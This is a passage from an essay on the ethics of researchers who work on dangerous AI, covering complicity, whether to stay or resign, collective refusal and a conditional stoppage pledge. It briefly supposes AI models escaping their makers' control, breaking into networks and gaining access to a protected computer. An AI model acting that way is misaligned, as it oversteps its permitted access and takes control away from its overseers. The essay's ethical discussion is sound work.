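Even if refusing the job would change nothing, taking it might still make the engineer complicit, meaning that she would knowingly contribute to a wrong that others commit. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams described George, an unemployed chemist who is offered a job developing chemical and biological weapons, which he opposes. If he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take the job. If only consequences matter, George should accept. Williams thought this reasoning left out each person's special responsibility for their own actions.

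The philosopher Seumas Miller gives a starker example in Rappert and Selgelid's *On the Dual Uses of Science and Ethics* (2013). Five men each stab a sixth man once, and he dies. No single stab is necessary or sufficient to kill him, but each attacker is fully responsible for the death. If being replaceable were an excuse, the engineer's replacement could use it too, and nobody who built a dangerous system would be to blame.

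In *No Consolation For Kalashnikov*, Forge defends the principle that nobody should knowingly supply a way of harming people without a good justification. He doesn't discuss there whether another designer would have supplied the same means, but under his principle that is irrelevant. Thomas Douglas compares scientists to people who try to reduce their carbon emissions. One person's emissions may make no significant difference, but that person can still have a reason not to join a group that together does wrong.

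A related excuse is that others are bound to discover something dangerous eventually, so well-meaning people should get there first. Koepsell (2009), in *On Genies and Bottles*, calls this the "eventual" fallacy, because over a long enough time it would justify any research at all. He suggests going ahead only if

L + P > R

where L is the likelihood that others will discover and use the thing independently, P is the protection that research now could provide, and R is the risk of doing it. For smallpox research he sets L at 70, P at 10 and R at 90, so the research fails the test.

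The formula is crude because it adds a probability to a benefit. Research that protects nobody could pass just because a rival is almost certain to do it. Researchers would do better to ask how much sooner the discovery would come and what anyone could do with the extra time. A researcher who finds a new way for AI models to break into networks a year before criminals do has a good reason to continue if software makers can use that year to fix the flaws, but being first achieves little if they can't.

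Complicity also requires a wrong to be complicit in, and most AI development is not weapons work. Forge says that weapons are the only artefacts designed to kill, so a truck's designer is not responsible when a terrorist drives it into a crowd. His principle would rule out writing targeting software for an autonomous weapon, but not working on an ordinary language model. Miller's broader principle is that one should not foreseeably give others the means to intentionally do great harm. This principle can be overridden. It covers a model that would help criminals attack hospitals, but not one that escapes its makers' control, because Miller excludes accidents. For accidents, a researcher has the ordinary duty not to be reckless.

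The standard in official statements is lower. According to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*, science academies in more than 60 countries endorsed a 2005 statement that scientists should refuse research with "only harmful consequences". Hardly any machine learning project fits that description, so the statement rules out very little work in the field.

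### Staying or leaving

The best argument for staying in a risky project is that a careful person can make it safer. Jai Galliott, who works on military technology and ethics, defends this view in *Debate on the Ethics of Developing AI for Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Galliott and Forge, 2021). He holds that people with more power to fix a problem have a greater obligation to try, and he warns against waiting until a "less reputable manufacturer" has taken over. Designers could, for instance, program a weapon to recognise the Red Cross symbol and abort the strike. Similarly, a researcher who tests an AI model before its release may be able to delay it, and knows things about it that no outsider does. If everyone who worries about the danger resigns, people who don't worry about it will make these decisions.

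Joseph Rotblat, who left the Manhattan Project, believed that Oppenheimer could have made an impact by speaking up early, according to Scientific American's *The Manhattan Project Shows Scientists’ Moral and Ethical Responsibilities*. This supports staying on a project only if the researcher will object while the decisions are still open.

Forge's argument for leaving is that designers lose control of what they design. Soviet factories built T-34 tanks to fight the Nazis, which was justified, but the army later used tanks of the same design to suppress uprisings in East Germany and Hungary. Similarly, a company keeps a training method after the careful researcher who developed it has resigned or lost an argument. People who stay may also reassure the public, who could reasonably assume that the danger isn't serious if the experts are still working on it. And they are poor judges of their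 own influence, because good pay, likeable colleagues and interesting problems make it easier to believe that they are doing more good inside.

Forge adds that failing to prevent harm is not blameworthy, so nobody has to stay in a job to prevent it. This is too lenient as a general rule, since it would excuse an engineer who noticed a dangerous fault and said nothing. But he is right that a duty to prevent harm seldom requires taking a particular job.

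Whether the case for staying or leaving is stronger depends mostly on the work. Someone who tests models for dangerous abilities does little to speed up development, and a careless replacement could miss a lot. The opposite is true for an engineer who makes training faster. Anyone who stays to have influence should be able to name a decision in the past year that went differently because of them. It would also help to write down in advance what would make them leave, and to show the list to a friend outside the company.

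### Why refusing alone is hard

Miller treats research as joint action, in which people each do a part towards an end that none could reach alone. In a battle, for example, a mortar squad, a group of pilots and an infantry platoon each act jointly, and their actions combine into a larger joint action. Similarly, the teams that collect data, design the training and run the computers produce a language model together, and all of them can be jointly responsible for what it foreseeably does.

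Each person's share of responsibility can be very small when many people contribute over many years. Miller thinks that scientists may bear no responsibility for a harm that is improbable, far in the future and dependent on many other people's choices. That would excuse a researcher who wrote an old paper on a general training method, but not staff at a frontier AI company who agree with colleagues who put the risk of human extinction within a decade above 10 per cent.

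Miller describes four ways in which competition makes restraint difficult, and machine learning has them all.

- A company may go ahead with a dangerous experiment because it expects a less scrupulous rival to do so. Its scientists usually don't make the decision, and their own interests are tied to the company's.
- University researchers compete for status and grants.
- Governments want their own industries and armed forces to stay ahead, so they may regulate too little.
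- A secretive group can use everyone else's published results without sharing its own, and may eventually overtake them.

In the first and third cases, if a researcher refuses alone, the work may simply go to somebody less careful, so it makes more sense to try to refuse with others.

Many researchers say they would refuse to work on weapons. In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues report a survey from September and October 2019 of people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. Of the 3,030 researchers they contacted, 524 responded. Thirty-one per cent said they would resign or threaten to if their organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons, and 25 per cent said they would speak out in the media or online. Among those who opposed other researchers working on such weapons, 42 per cent said they would resign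 or threaten to, 75 per cent said they would avoid the work themselves, and fewer than 1 per cent said they would do nothing.

These answers are now mainly of historical interest. They are only intentions, threatening to resign is much easier than resigning, and academics were more likely than others to respond. Judging by what staff have done, the real figure seems much lower. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen reportedly resigned. Google did not renew the contract, so a few resignations may be enough when thousands of colleagues support them. In 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, but most of the company staff who gave warnings that year kept their jobs.

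### A pledge that takes effect only if others sign

Forge proposed that scientists form a collective, do weapons research only under an immediate threat, and keep the patents so that they could later withdraw permission to use their inventions. He admitted this might be utopian. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* (May 2026) offers a more practical proposal. Researchers would promise to stop work on making AI more capable for at least K months, but only if at least N employees of every leading company made the same promise. They could take leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research. The proposed companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. A website would publish running totals without naming the companies, and would keep the signers' names secret until enough people had signed.

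Suppose N is 100 and the totals at the seven companies are 240, 180, 150, 130, 110, 60 and 5. Then 875 people have signed, but nobody has to stop, because two companies have fewer than 100 signatures.

Signing a pledge to stop work only if enough others sign is much cheaper, on average, than walking out alone. Suppose a three-month stoppage would cost an engineer $100,000 in pay, plus a 20 per cent chance of losing a job worth $500,000 to her. The expected cost of stopping is then $200,000. If she thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that enough people will sign, the expected cost of her pledge is $10,000. But if there is also a 2 per cent chance that her name leaks and she loses her job, that adds another $10,000, doubling the expected cost of signing.

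Leaks are hard to rule out. The organisers would have to check that signers work where they say they do, and the proposer sees no way to verify a work email address without the risk of alerting the employer. The list would also be an obvious target for hackers. If the stoppage began, every employer would learn the names anyway.

The law may not protect signers from retaliation. In the United States, it protects many employees who strike over pay or working conditions, but it excludes supervisors, and it may not cover a strike over a product's danger to the public. It generally doesn't protect people who come to work and refuse only some of their tasks, so doing only safety research could be one of the riskiest ways to keep the promise, though it might look like the mildest.

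Workers on H-1B visas who lose their job have about 60 days to find another employer to sponsor them. The proposal cites an estimate that about two thirds of the top AI talent in the United States was educated elsewhere, though some of these people are now citizens or permanent residents. Universities could help by agreeing to sponsor signers whom a company dismisses. Without such help, it would be unfair to expect the same promise from everyone.

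Researchers in China might risk more than their jobs. Leaving out Alibaba and DeepSeek would make the threshold easier to reach, but those companies could then catch up. One commenter on the proposal expected the less trusted developers, including Meta, xAI and DeepSeek, to be two to five months behind the leader. On that estimate, the leaders would lose part of their advantage in a stoppage of a few weeks and all of it in a complete halt of a year.

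Competition law generally forbids rival companies from agreeing to limit output. Employees who decide for themselves to stop work are in a different position, but the legal risk grows if chief scientists sign a pledge to stop, because a court might treat it as an agreement between their companies. This is awkward because their absence would slow the work most.

The direct effect could also be tiny. If 100 of a company's 2,000 researchers stop work for three months, and all 2,000 are equally productive, the company loses 5 per cent of three months' work, which is four or five days. If half of them stop, it loses about six and a half weeks. A threshold set as a share of each company's research staff would therefore work better than a fixed number.

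The pledge would be valuable mainly as evidence. *Pacing the Frontier* did not commit its signers to do anything themselves, whereas signers of this pledge would be accepting a real sacrifice. Staff at industrial laboratories could not take the physicists' pledge against Star Wars without in effect promising to resign, and a conditional promise partly solves this problem. The proposer thinks even a failed pledge would help by showing that the industry can't regulate itself. But people might also conclude that researchers don't consider the danger serious, when in fact they didn't sign because they were afraid of losing their visas.

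The proposer could not run the scheme and offered it to anyone who could. In the meantime, researchers can try the same idea on a smaller scale. Six people on a team could agree not to sign off on any model that has skipped its safety tests. Their manager could easily replace one of them but would have trouble replacing all six before the release.

### What each person should do

According to *The Responsible Scientist* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Forge holds that scientists are required not to cause harm but only encouraged to prevent it. It seems more reasonable to also require people to prevent serious harm when doing so takes little sacrifice. Acts that could end someone's career are praiseworthy but not required, unless that person has so much influence that the likely benefit is very large.

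What researchers can easily do depends on their position. In *Outcomes of Scientific Research*, Forge attributes any difference between the duties of university and industrial scientists to the institutions they work in. A student and a company researcher might run the same experiment, but only the company researcher can test an unreleased model and report what it does.

| Position | Duties | Praiseworthy extras |
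|---|---|---|
| Student | Learn the main arguments about AI's dangers; ask how others could misuse a project before starting it | Turn down a harmful project when this could delay the degree |
| Reviewer | Read what a paper says about harm; flag a dangerous release that has no safeguards | Volunteer for extra ethics reviews |
| Professor | Teach students about misuse; let them decline a project without penalty; check a model before publishing its weights | Give up a large grant from a company whose work seems reckless |
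| Conference chair | Have qualified people examine flagged papers; decide in advance how to handle a method too dangerous to print in full | Turn away a major sponsor that hides dangerous results |
| Company researcher | Report test results accurately, including bad ones; refuse to disable safeguards secretly; listen when colleagues propose joint action | Sign a conditional pledge; resign in protest; go public without legal protection |
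| Company chief scientist | Set test results that would stop training, and keep to them; protect staff who object; press for a joint slowdown | Resign and give up valuable shares if the company overrules a necessary halt |

Some of these duties have precedents in other fields. *The Idea of Precaution*, which is about environmental biotechnology, holds that researchers and their institutions should alert the authorities and the public early to developments that may call for precautions, and that universities should teach students how to deal with risk and uncertainty. A chief scientist has the heaviest duties because a single decision can affect the work of thousands of people. A junior researcher might press for a joint slowdown by raising it at one meeting, but a chief scientist who believes the work is too dangerous should keep raising it with the chief executive and the board.

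### Does this ask too much, or too little?

Even asking about misuse can be risky for a student if the supervisor takes it as an accusation. The supervisor is at fault in that case, and the student can reasonably ask someone else. Senior researchers should raise the subject first, for example by discussing the possible misuse of their own work at a group meeting. None of the student's duties should take more than a few hours or put a degree at risk. A company researcher's duties can be more demanding, because reporting a bad result may annoy a manager who wants to release the model. But it is hard to see how anyone could do the job honestly without reporting such results.

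Others object that dividing up the duties excuses most people from thinking about misuse, since the conference has ethics reviewers and the company has a safety team. Thomas Douglas takes this division of moral labour seriously. Doctors, for example, may do their best for their own patients because other people decide how to share out medical resources fairly. Scientists might similarly leave misuse to specialists, who know more about it and can assess a whole type of research at once.

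He gives two reasons why this doesn't fully excuse scientists. First, it excuses them only if the specialists do their job, and in 2014 most ethics committees considered how researchers did their experiments without asking how others might misuse the results. Second, even when the specialists do their job, scientists lose very little by making a quick check of their own in the rare cases where the danger is clear and severe.

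The same reasoning applies to machine learning. A researcher who writes a paper on sorting holiday photographs can leave the question of misuse to the conference's ethics reviewers. But if a researcher's model has just gained access to a protected computer, they should call the safety team that day rather than assume it already knows.
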